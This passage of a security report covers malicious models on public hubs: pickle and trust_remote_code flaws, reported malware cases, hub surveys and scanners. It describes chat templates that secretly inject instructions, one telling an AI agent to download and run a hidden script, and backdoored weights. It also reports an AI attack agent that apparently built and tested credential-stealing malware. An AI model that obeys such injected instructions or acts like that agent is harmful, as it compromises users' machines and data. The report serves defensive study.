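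A repository can be dangerous even if its weights are in safetensors. For example, Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released the weights in safetensors. Loading this extra file without restrictions carries the same risk as loading a pickle checkpoint.

A repository can also include Python code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, has built-in code for many architectures, and the developer of a model with a new architecture can include the necessary code in the repository. Transformers downloads and runs this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default. Turning it on means running the uploader's program, so a safe weight format is not a good reason to do this for a stranger's model.

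Two flaws published in 2026 let a malicious configuration file get around the trust_remote_code setting. Transformers reads this file before building the model, and it normally contains details such as the number of layers. With the first flaw, CVE-2026-4372, the file could make Transformers download and run code from the hub without warning the user, even with the setting off.

Pluto Security, which found the flaw, explains in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* that exploiting it also required an optional package called kernels, which downloads faster versions of some of a model's calculations. Transformers loaded these without checking trust_remote_code. Users were at risk if they had kernels installed, used a Transformers version from 4.56.0 through 5.2.x and loaded a malicious model. The first vulnerable version came out on 29 August 2025 and the fix, version 5.3.0, on 4 March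 2026, which left users exposed for 187 days.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions during this period, but only about 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package. Neither number measures how many people were at risk, since one person or automated system can download a package many times. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack but didn't report any victims.

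OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, a wider range than Pluto Security's. Pluto Security's range is probably more accurate, because the company identified the change that introduced the flaw, while OSV marks its origin as unknown. In either case, the fix is version 5.3.0, which stops the configuration file from setting the internal options involved and requires trust_remote_code for kernels from outside an official Hugging Face collection.

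Hugging Face released the fix within ten days of the first report, but the public record of the flaw did not appear until 24 May, 81 days later. Until then, the release notes listed a security vulnerability among routine changes, without explaining that it could let a model run code. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-5241, involved LightGlue, a model for matching points between images. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), Transformers took the value of trust_remote_code from the model's configuration file in one loading step, even if the user had explicitly turned the setting off. A repository's configuration file could therefore allow the repository's own code to run. The record, published on 3 June, lists only version 5.2.0 as affected, so upgrading to 5.3.0 avoids both flaws.

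Pluto Security says the flaw it found resembles CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch, because in both cases a model could run code despite a setting meant to prevent it. The company recommends loading models in an isolated environment without access to passwords or the internet. A malicious model might still run code there, but it would have less data to steal and could not send that data out.

### GGUF files and chat templates

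A GGUF file consists of a header, a metadata table, a table describing the arrays, some padding, and the weights, in that order. Düzgün explains that programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts of the file that the header and tables point to, and ignore anything after the last array. A GGUF file with an entire program added to the end therefore loads and works normally, whereas a safetensors file with one extra byte won't load.

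The added program can't run until someone or something extracts and starts it, which is why the Mir2k uploader also changed the chat templates. A tool can detect added bytes by comparing the end of the last array with the length of the file. Düzgün's gguf-radar looks for such bytes without running anything, and can rebuild the file without them, leaving the weights unchanged.

Safetensors' check on file length doesn't reveal data hidden inside the weights, because hiding it there doesn't add any bytes. Düzgün notes that the 2021 EvilModel study stored malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. Loading those weights wouldn't run the malware, since another program would have to extract it first.

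A chat template can affect a model's behaviour without changing its weights or running an attacker's program. A language model reads one continuous text, so before each reply the template combines the separate messages of the conversation and adds markers that show who wrote each one. It can also add a general instruction, such as to answer politely. The chat window doesn't show the markers or the instruction to the user.

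Chat templates are small programs written in the Jinja language, so they can add different text depending on the conversation. A dishonest uploader could write a template that adds an instruction to recommend a particular shop whenever the user mentions cooking. The user would see the recommendation but not the instruction. A company that tested the same weights with a different template would not find the instruction either.

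GGUF files store the chat template in their metadata. Programs such as llama.cpp run it in a restricted environment without access to Python, which blocks the usual ways for a template to reach the operating system. The template can still add instructions to the model's prompt, as laboratory experiments have confirmed. If the model is part of an agent that can run commands, these can include an instruction to run one.

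Repositories with safetensors or PyTorch weights usually keep their templates in a separate text file, so switching from GGUF to safetensors doesn't remove this danger. But people can read a template, unlike weights. A user can compare it with the original developer's version or replace it with one they trust.

### What the weights have learned

If the sentiment classifier that favours a made-up brand were saved as a safetensors file, its header could be identical to a clean classifier's, with the same tensor names, types and shapes, because the backdoor changes only the weights. The safetensors library doesn't check whether the weights are sensible, and even accepts infinity and NaN ("not a number") as values.

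Weights-only mode would load the classifier too, because it restricts the functions a file can use, not the values of the weights. Kellas and colleagues exclude backdoored weights from the attacks PickleBall is meant to stop. A company that accepts only safetensors files can prevent the weights file from running code, unless the loader has a flaw, but it still has to find out by other means whether the classifier will treat every brand fairly.

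## Reported cases of malicious models on public hubs

Researchers have repeatedly found malicious models on Hugging Face since early 2024. Most of the early ones were pickle files that ran code when loaded. By late 2026, some attackers had stopped relying on the weights and instead supplied Python code alongside them or tried to get a user or an AI agent to run a command.

### Pickle files, 2024 to 2026

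In early 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that did something hidden when a user loaded them. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes the work as research into how models can run code on users' machines. Hugging Face had detected none of the 100, according to the news article *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. Most appeared to be harmless tests by researchers or curious users, but JFrog said by email that 10 were "truly malicious", meaning that loading them compromised the user's security.

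It is often unclear from a model file alone whether its maker meant it as a test. One flagged model, goober2, tried to open a reverse shell, which lets someone run commands on the victim's machine remotely. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that goober2 and many of the other flagged models apparently came from KREONET, a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them. Anyone who loaded goober2 still risked giving a stranger control of their machine. About 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch, and the rest used TensorFlow Keras.

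In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two PyTorch models with malicious code that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe, and named the technique nullifAI. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply chain attacks, the malware opened a reverse shell to a fixed address. The models' pickle files were broken but could still run code. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of hearing about them, and the scanner Picklescan was updated to detect threats in broken pickle files.

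ReversingLabs thought the two models looked more like a trial of a new method than an attack in progress. Neither imitated a popular model or had a name that people might mistake for one, so few users had a reason to download them.

Rapid7, which sells security products, describes pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that install remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control a computer. It also says researchers have found pickles that deliver Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. Professional security testers and criminals both use these tools, so finding one in a model doesn't establish the uploader's intent.

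Attackers were still using pickles in 2026. On 30 March, a pseudonymous researcher found a repository called LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model that posed as Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, halaali198 (2026) explains that the repository had no real weights. It held a 10.2 KB pickle, far too small for a language model, that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet finished. The researcher alerted Hugging Face and Amazon, which hosted the server, and the model was removed. The word "Testing" in the account's name leaves some doubt about its purpose, though a private test would not need to disguise the file as a well-known model.

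### A fake OpenAI model at the top of the rankings

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), describes a model card copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, with a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

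The script pretended to train a model, then fetched a command from a public website and ran it without showing a window. On Windows, this led to a program that stole browser passwords and login cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently. Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attacker could change what victims' computers ran without changing the repository. A scan of the repository's files would have missed the program that stole the data.

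The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending models list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The attacker probably manufactured the repository's popularity, so fine-tuners could not rely on it as a sign of quality.

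Some of these accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April with names such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All six contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. HiddenLayer found that the attackers shared a server with an earlier campaign that used a malicious JavaScript package, and suspects a wider operation against open-source software. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine rather than try to clean it.

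### A fake Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency

Pluto Security reported a larger campaign in October 2026, with 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts and more than 32,000 total downloads. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes how it worked. Starting in September, the attacker uploaded what appeared to be small test versions of Qwen2. The intended victims ran Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for serving models, on servers with graphics processors. If they turned on trust_remote_code, the repository's Python code ran before any weights loaded, without exploiting a software flaw.

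MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, the most popular of the repositories, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it if it stopped. The script also deleted miners that other attackers had installed. Some versions opened a reverse shell, and a later one could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run software, and take over the host machine.

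Hugging Face's automatic checks didn't detect the attack. The scanners from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but ordinary Python code caused the harm here. Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov published the report on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy was still available under another account.

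The fake qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but Pluto warns that this is not the number of infected servers. The evidence of harm is better in this case than in most. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. It also saw nine machines, probably in one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. Pluto suspects a Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, based on Chinese-language comments in the code, servers at Alibaba Cloud and the times of day when the attacker was active, but nobody has confirmed the attacker's identity.

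### An AI agent that leaked its own keys

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported a malicious model that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a repository called llama-3.2-1b-tuned that day. The repository contained a program that steals credentials, such as passwords and access keys, where a user would expect model weights.

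The malicious program could start in three ways. The configuration file pointed to Python code that would run if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. Two pickle files contained the same program. The chat template contained code meant to escape the restricted environment in which software normally runs templates. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickles by default and Transformers blocks the template, so a user with current versions of both was mainly at risk from trust_remote_code. Some servers run templates without restrictions, so they were also exposed to the code in the chat template.

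Once started, the program collected the keys and passwords in its environment, along with details of the machine and its GPUs, and saved them as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The attacker therefore needed no separate server for the stolen data, and a company monitoring for connections to unfamiliar addresses would have seen only traffic to Hugging Face.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested its malware on the machine that had made it and published its own secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of its tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent was ARTEX, an AI system for attacking computers, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The leaked data showed that the agent was also operating a phishing server and relays to disguise where internet traffic came from.

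The account next published nine malformed repositories to test how a model loader would handle them. Five hours after publishing its first model, the account, by then renamed, published mistral-7b-utterance, which contained no weights or pickle files. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The program in this model searched for folders and services that appear to belong to a particular model-serving platform, so the operator may have been targeting a specific company.

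Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two posed as usable models, nine were the malformed tests, and the other two, lootrepo and loot, seem to have been for stolen data. JFrog found no data from outside victims. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent, who could have been a criminal or a security tester who hadn't told Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup points out that the method would take little effort to repeat under a new name.

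### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

Two days later, Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face on behalf of Malspark, an open-source security project. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the hub had 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, which together held 2.56 petabytes of weights. The scan also read 572,184 chat templates without running any of them (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model*, 2026). It found five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

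On 22 November, a new account named Mir2k created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected companies to release, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two received "uncensored" models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. Both contained a Windows trojan after the weights, but their chat templates were clean at first.

On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates made the model begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan. The first version worked only if the model file was in a particular folder. The attacker seems to have noticed this limitation and fixed it, because the second version searched for the file more widely.

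The trojan, called ollie, steals browser passwords, targets two cryptocurrency wallets, and records keystrokes, the screen and the webcam. It mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. It restarts every ten minutes and marks itself as critical to Windows, so stopping it crashes the machine. However, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from a German site about AI, notes that the trojan can't read passwords protected by Chrome's newer encryption.

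The trojan was in the file before the template contained the command to start it, so a company that inspected only the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. A product that always loaded the latest version could then have received the malicious template a day later. Staying on the inspected version would have kept out the command but left the dormant trojan in the file. Inspecting the end of the file would have exposed the trojan on either day.

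The timdedid account published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and aimed them at people who work in security. When a user's message contained a very common English phrase, the model's chat template added a fake system instruction to the model's input. The instruction told an AI agent with access to Windows commands to download a script from a hacked website and run it in a hidden window. The attack would work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it would have done is unknown.

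Researchers had already demonstrated parts of this method. In July 2025, 16 months before these attacks, Pillar Security showed that a GGUF template could contain hidden instructions. Düzgün found no earlier public report of anyone combining such a template with a program hidden after the weights.

The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Mir2k's two had 1,488 and 458, and timdedid's three had 482 together. Düzgün's headline reports more than 2,400 victims, although the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. KIberblick criticises the headline and notes that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Some downloads of Mir2k's repositories happened before the template contained the command. By 28 November, the day after Malspark published its findings, the total had risen to 2,807. Some of the extra downloads may have come from people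 who wanted to study the files.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files, possibly in part because of their size. KIberblick cites Hugging Face's documentation, which says the hub's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many GGUF language models are larger than that.

All five repositories were still online on 27 November. Hugging Face then disabled them for breaching its content policy, and KIberblick confirmed on 29 November that none was available. But a copy of timdedid's model, with 173 downloads, remained on Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models. KIberblick found that the copy's cryptographic fingerprint matched the one Malspark had published. Disabling a repository on one hub doesn't affect copies on other hubs, in companies' registries or on users' machines.

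The five malicious models Düzgün found, about one for every 45,000 GGUF repositories, may not be all that Hugging Face had. The five are GGUF files with hidden programs or instructions, and a tool built to find those can miss other attacks, such as the Python script in the fake qwen2-tiny. The scan also covered only what was public on one day, by which time Hugging Face had already disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories.

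### Attacks, tests and changing methods

Most of the models that JFrog reported in 2024 were probably tests, as were the two from ReversingLabs. By contrast, the makers of 40 later repositories apparently wanted to steal or earn money. These were the fake Privacy Filter and its six relatives, Pluto's 31 repositories and Mir2k's two. The fake Qwen2 from March, timdedid's models and the AI agent's repositories are harder to classify because nobody knows who made them or exactly why. Attacks may have become more common, or more people may have been looking for them by 2026.

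The methods changed too, and with them the defences that would have worked.

| Case | What starts the attacker's program | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| goober2 (2024), the nullifAI models (2025) and lqc_model (2026) | Loading a pickle file | A restricted loader |
| Fake Privacy Filter (May 2026) | The user runs a script, as the model card instructs | Not running the script |
| Fake qwen2-tiny (October 2026) | Loading the model with trust_remote_code on | Leaving the setting off |
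| llama-3.2-1b-tuned (November 2026) | Python code, a pickle or a chat template | Leaving the setting off and restricting both pickles and templates |
| Mir2k's models (November 2026) | The user runs a command from the model's answer | Not running the command |
| timdedid's models (November 2026) | An AI agent follows a hidden instruction | Not letting the agent run commands |

PyTorch's restricted loader, now the default, may have encouraged attackers to look for other methods. The cases are too few to prove this, and two of the 2026 attackers still used pickles. But a user who loaded every weights file safely could still have fallen for most of the later attacks. In several of them, the defence depended on whether the user ran a script, changed a setting or trusted a command, and a hub's scanner can't make those decisions.

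Some reports of malware on Hugging Face do not involve models. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, April 2026) described a malicious JavaScript package whose operator stored malware on the site and put stolen data in private datasets there. The victims had installed the package and might never have visited Hugging Face. In December, *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories that advertised fake game cheats. One of the installers contained a password stealer. Criminals find Hugging Face a convenient place to host files, but counting these cases as malicious models would greatly inflate the total.

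### Downloads, victims and the people who find attacks

A malicious model's download count is a poor measure of the harm it did. The fake Privacy Filter had by far the most downloads, but most of them were probably fake, and HiddenLayer named no victims in its report. The fake qwen2-tiny had about an eighth as many downloads, yet Pluto saw machines mining cryptocurrency for the attacker. In the AI agent case, the agent's own machine was the only one known to have lost data.

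Someone who downloads a malicious model may never load it, or may load it without harm because their software blocks the attack or they ignore the command. But one download can lead to several infections if a company copies the model to many servers.

JFrog, ReversingLabs, Rapid7, HiddenLayer and Pluto Security all sell security products or services, so they benefit when people worry about malicious models. Their findings may still be accurate. Hugging Face took down repositories that several of them reported, and KIberblick's check of the Ollama copy supports Düzgün's account. But this incentive can affect how they present a case. JFrog flagged about 100 models but considered 10 of them truly malicious, so a reader who sees only the first figure gets a very different impression from one who sees both.

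These reports show that people attack users through model hubs, but not how often, because nobody knows how many attackers have stayed hidden. Pluto's discovery depended partly on the attacker's carelessness with backup files, and a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for longer.

### Backdoored weights

None of the reports on these cases describes an attack that used backdoored weights. The "silent backdoor" in the title of JFrog's report is a way into the user's computer, not a behaviour the model learned. The fake qwen2-tiny, lqc_model and mistral-7b-utterance had no real weights that could contain a backdoor. In Mir2k's files, the trojan came after the weights, and the template caused the model to produce the command.

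The absence of backdoored weights from these cases is weak evidence that nobody has published them on a hub. The cases are not a complete record of attacks, and incidents involving backdoored weights could be documented elsewhere. People who search for malicious models also tend to look for code and hidden instructions, which backdoored weights don't need. To identify a backdoor in the weights, someone would have to notice the model misbehaving and then work out that its maker intended the behavior and that it wasn't just a mistake by the model.

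Attackers may also have had little reason to backdoor a model's behaviour. The person behind the fake qwen2-tiny could start earning money as soon as a server loaded the script. Someone who backdoors a sentiment classifier has to train a model good enough for people to use, then wait for someone to put it in a product where the misbehaviour is valuable. This makes backdoors less attractive for ordinary theft, but not necessarily for an attacker with a particular target and plenty of time.

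Mir2k's "uncensored" models came with a trojan, and whoever altered their weights could also have trained a backdoor into them. Removing the trojan with Düzgün's tool would have left that backdoor in place.

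## Surveys of hubs and of the software that uses their models

Researchers and security companies found most of the reported attacks one or a few at a time, sometimes by luck, so judging how common dangerous models are requires a systematic count. Some surveys count files that contain an attacker's code, others count files in formats that could contain it, and one traces the software that refers to flagged models. Files in risky formats and flagged models far outnumber malicious files, so readers need to know which of these a reported figure counts.

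### Malicious files

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues built MalHug, a system that searches Hugging Face for malicious code in models and datasets. They included datasets because these could come with loading scripts, Python programs that at the time ran by default when a user loaded the data. MalHug works in stages and doesn't run the code it inspects.

1. It extracts any code that loading would run. For a pickle-based model, it lists the pickle's instructions and looks for ones that import or call something. If it finds any, it uses Trail of Bits' tool Fickling to turn the instructions into a more readable form. For a Keras model, it looks for Lambda layers and recovers the source code of the functions inside them.
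2. It compares the code with a list of risky functions, such as those that run commands, open network connections or delete files.
3. It traces how data moves through the code. Plenty of harmless programs read a computer's settings, and plenty contact a website. A program that reads the settings and then sends them to a website is more suspicious.
4. It searches for known patterns of malicious commands and disguised code, which a list of Python functions would miss.

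Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, ran MalHug for more than three months on its own copy of Hugging Face. The copy held 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, about 179 terabytes, and left out repositories with restricted access. MalHug found nine malicious dataset scripts and 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800 models. Nearly a fifth of the model repositories were empty, and among the rest the rate was about one in 6,300.

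The list of risky functions would have been of little use alone, because it matched 3,775 uses of getattr in model files, and Zhao and colleagues found none of them malicious. The other functions they list for pickle files, such as exec and eval, appeared only 78 times. They classed 76 pickle-based models and 15 Keras models as malicious. MalHug had found 72 Keras Lambda layers, so most of them were apparently harmless.

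Experienced researchers then reviewed the suspicious code by hand and concluded that some of it came from proofs of concept, which demonstrate an attack without doing direct harm, so not all 91 models were attacks. It can be hard to tell the two apart. One account, star23, had published ten of the models, labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but they still opened reverse shells to servers in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Other finds could not be excused as research, including a dataset script that stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server.

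The malicious files dated from March 2022 to June 2024, with the highest shares in the first two quarters of 2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that malicious activity was becoming more frequent or more sophisticated. That may be right, but the hub was also growing. A copy made in 2024 would also lack any malicious models that Hugging Face had already removed, so it would undercount those from earlier years.

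Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, traced 12,973 models to see whether loading them set off malicious code. They found 14 malicious models and had 72 false alarms, so about five in six alarms were wrong. Their rate of one malicious model in about 930 is more than eight times MalHug's. The rate depends heavily on which models are sampled, so this difference doesn't mean that they caught eight times the share of malicious models. Neither study could measure how many malicious models it missed, because nobody has a complete list to check against.

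In the most recent count, a November 2026 scan, Düzgün found five malicious repositories among 226,310 with GGUF files. The scan covered one family of attack, and MalHug would have missed all five because it doesn't analyse GGUF files. The fall from one in 7,800 to one in 45,000 is therefore not evidence that Hugging Face became safer between 2024 and 2026.

### Files in risky formats

File formats are easier to count than attacks because a researcher can usually identify a format without judging anyone's intentions. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 10,125 files with one of 13 extensions that can indicate a pickle file.

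Qin and colleagues counted 8,859 of these files as pickles because Hugging Face's pickle scanner had a valid result for them. They checked the rest themselves, for example by trying to load the PyTorch files in an isolated container and by looking for pickles inside the archives of NVIDIA's NeMo checkpoints. This added 685 files, for a total of 9,544 in 929 repositories (9.3%).

Some repositories with pickles are very popular, so even a small share of repositories can account for many model loads. One OpenAI file had 7.2 million downloads a month, and an IBM file without a valid scan result had 2.6 million.

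Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of the scanned files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that use getattr. The researchers also found nothing malicious in the 685 files without a valid scan result.

This is reassuring about popular new models, but Qin and colleagues do not report a similar inspection of the 2,998 "caution" files, about a third of those scanned. Their threshold of 1,000 downloads a month also excludes the obscure repositories where many attacks begin. The fake Qwen2 model from March 2026, which had 108 downloads, would not have qualified.

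Earlier surveys found much higher shares of risky formats. Zhao and colleagues report that more than 55% of the models on Hugging Face in July 2024 used pickle-based formats. Casey and colleagues examined the 4,023 most-downloaded repositories and found that 59% of model files were in formats they call unsafe. The difference between surveys does not show that pickle's share fell from more than half to 9.3% in two years.

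Casey and colleagues count NumPy and ONNX files as unsafe, whereas Zhao and colleagues rate both formats as safe, so even the two 2024 figures measure different things. Zhao and colleagues included models of any age and popularity, counted a repository more than once if it offered several formats, and sorted files by extension, which does not reliably show whether a file uses pickle. Pickle has probably become less common among new models, but a reliable estimate of the decline would need the same sampling rules and definition of pickle in both years.

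### Where flagged models turn up

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens downstream, starting from a list of flagged models in Insights DB, a database from the security company Protect AI, whose scans Hugging Face displays on its site. The database listed 16,977 flagged models in January 2026. That would be only about 1.2% even of the 1.4 million repositories it had covered by April 2025.

The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the exact name of each flagged model and noted which matching repositories also publish software packages. On Hugging Face, they used the tags that link a fine-tuned model to its parent, and searched for Spaces whose code mentions a flagged model.

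| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuning on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 fine-tuned descendants |
| Hosted applications (Spaces) | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The search found no mention of about 78% of the flagged models in public GitHub code. The number of mentions varies widely among the rest. A tiny Hugging Face test model has the most, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories. The sentiment classifier lxyuan/distilbert-student has 594, the most of any non-test model.

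Four parents also account for almost half of the 419 fine-tuned descendants: the object detector Ultralytics/YOLO11 with 100, BARTBana_v5 with 50, medalpaca-7b with 32 and the sentiment classifier with 24. The classifier's descendants have more than half of the 22,963 downloads that Nguyen and colleagues counted for all 419.

Nguyen and colleagues describe these family trees as a way for vulnerabilities to spread, but descendants usually inherit the file format rather than the malicious code. Someone who loads a malicious pickle checkpoint to fine-tune it runs the attacker's code. They then save the fine-tuned model from memory to a new file, which would not normally include that code. The new file may still be a pickle, as most of the classifier's descendants are, but that doesn't make it malicious. Insights DB flags only 43 of the 419 descendants.

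If a Space, which is a hosted application, loads a malicious pickle, the code runs on the server rather than the visitor's computer, but an attacker might still be able to read what visitors type or change the answers they get. The 1,239 Spaces had 10,837 likes in total, so people use some of them, but likes don't measure the number of users.

### What programs do with the models

A model's name in a program might be part of a call that loads the model, or it might be in a list the program never uses. To tell these cases apart, Nguyen and colleagues studied the code around the names. They kept only non-test Python files, which left 1,156 files in 817 repositories.

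For example, one of these files might store the name lxyuan/distilbert-student in a variable and later pass the variable to a function that loads models. In such a file, the researchers first replaced the model's name with a standard marker. The analysis tool Joern then turned the file into a graph whose points are pieces of code and whose lines show how values move between them and which conditions control them. The researchers followed the lines from the marker through the variable to the loading function, and discarded most of the unrelated code. Finally, an algorithm searched all the graphs for patterns that recurred across projects.

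This produced 809 patterns. The researchers removed those contained in larger ones, which left 195, and sorted these into four groups. In the simplest group, the program passes the model's name directly to a function that downloads or loads the model. In the second, as in the example, the program first stores the name in a variable. In the third, the program passes the name through a function of its own, which makes it harder for a reviewer to connect the flagged name with the place where the file loads. In the fourth, the program loads the model only if some condition holds.

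Nguyen and colleagues found no pattern that made loading conditional on a security check, such as comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with a trusted one. The conditions they saw determined which model to load or checked whether a copy was already on the machine. They also found no code that verified who had made a model or removed dangerous content from it. Instead, the programs relied on the default settings of libraries such as Transformers and PyTorch, and some turned protections off.

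This is good evidence that such checks are rare in public code, but it does not show that nobody makes them. The method finds what many projects have in common, so it could miss a check that only one or two contain. It also removed most fixed text from the graphs before the search, which may have removed any commit identifier a programmer wrote in the call to specify an exact version. A company that inspects models before they enter its registry also does not need to repeat the inspection in every program.

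Hinds and Kammel reached a similar conclusion from a different sample in *Silent Injection*. Among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub, they found 1,668 that use Transformers, and 99% of these were set up so that someone could silently substitute another model. They did not start from flagged models, so carelessness about where a model comes from doesn't seem to be limited to projects that use risky ones.

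### From a flag to a danger

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to determine how many of the programs would load a flagged file unsafely. They looked at 289 flagged models and the main libraries that could load them, excluding code that only downloads files. They counted a use as vulnerable if the program loaded the model in a way that could trigger the flagged problem, without a suitable safeguard. Of the 554 loading paths they examined, 553 were vulnerable by this definition.

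How strongly that result suggests that developers are running dangerous code depends on what counts as lacking a safeguard. In 272 cases, the program used a function that the researchers regard as having no safeguard against malicious pickles. In another 261, the program either turned off an available safeguard or didn't mention it. Turning a safeguard off is very different from not mentioning it. One PyTorch project in the study explicitly switches off the restricted loader, which leaves its users exposed on any version. A program that doesn't mention the setting gets the restricted loader if the user has a recent enough version of PyTorch, which the code alone may not show.

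Separately, 48 paths turned on trust_remote_code. This explicit choice is stronger evidence of risk but still doesn't show that any of the code was malicious.

The study's reviewers at the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that the rules for identifying vulnerable uses resembled the patterns the researchers had already used to find them, which makes near-total agreement less surprising. They also pointed out that the paper provides no evidence that anyone could exploit these uses. They still accepted it as a valuable step because earlier work had focused on the hubs, not the software that uses them.

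The flags can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues examined Ultralytics/YOLO11, the flagged model with the most descendants, and judged it harmless. Almost a quarter of the 419 descendants therefore come from a model whose flag appears to be a false alarm. Researchers who collect malicious models can make the same mistake. Qin and colleagues removed a Twitter sentiment model from an earlier collection of malicious files after they inspected it, ran it in isolation and found that it did nothing harmful.

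Many of the mentions on GitHub are also poor evidence of use. Only 817 of the 5,040 repositories, about one in six, name a flagged model in a Python file that isn't a test. The rest name one only in tests or non-Python files. Some of these are still real uses, such as the activepieces plugin that names the sentiment classifier, which the Python analysis leaves out because the plugin is in TypeScript. But TypeScript doesn't run Python pickles, so the mention alone doesn't show that a user's machine loads the risky file.

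The sentiment classifier has 594 mentions, so an attacker who gained control of its repository could reach many projects. That count isn't evidence that the current file is malicious, and Nguyen and colleagues treat flags as "risk indicators, not as definitive proof of exploitability or malicious intent". It is still worth converting the classifier to safetensors and having programs load that version, because this would remove the danger from its pickle whether or not anyone planned to exploit it.

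The counts can also be too low. Nguyen and colleagues think their search probably underestimates how widely flagged models are used, because it misses model names that a program assembles while it runs and many uses that leave no trace in public code. It also doesn't cover companies' private code or registries.

The surveys don't measure how common backdoored weights are, and none of the 289 models in the loading analysis was flagged even for an architectural backdoor.

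## Tests of model file scanners

The flags in these surveys come from scanners, so their value depends on how often scanners are right. A restricted loader blocks a dangerous file, whereas a scanner only reports what it finds, and someone else has to decide what to do.

### Lists of forbidden and allowed functions

Most scanners for pickle files check which functions and classes a file imports. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, checks these against a list of forbidden ones. According to Protect AI's *ModelScan*, the tool reads the file byte by byte as if it were text, searches for signs of unsafe code and grades each finding from low to critical.

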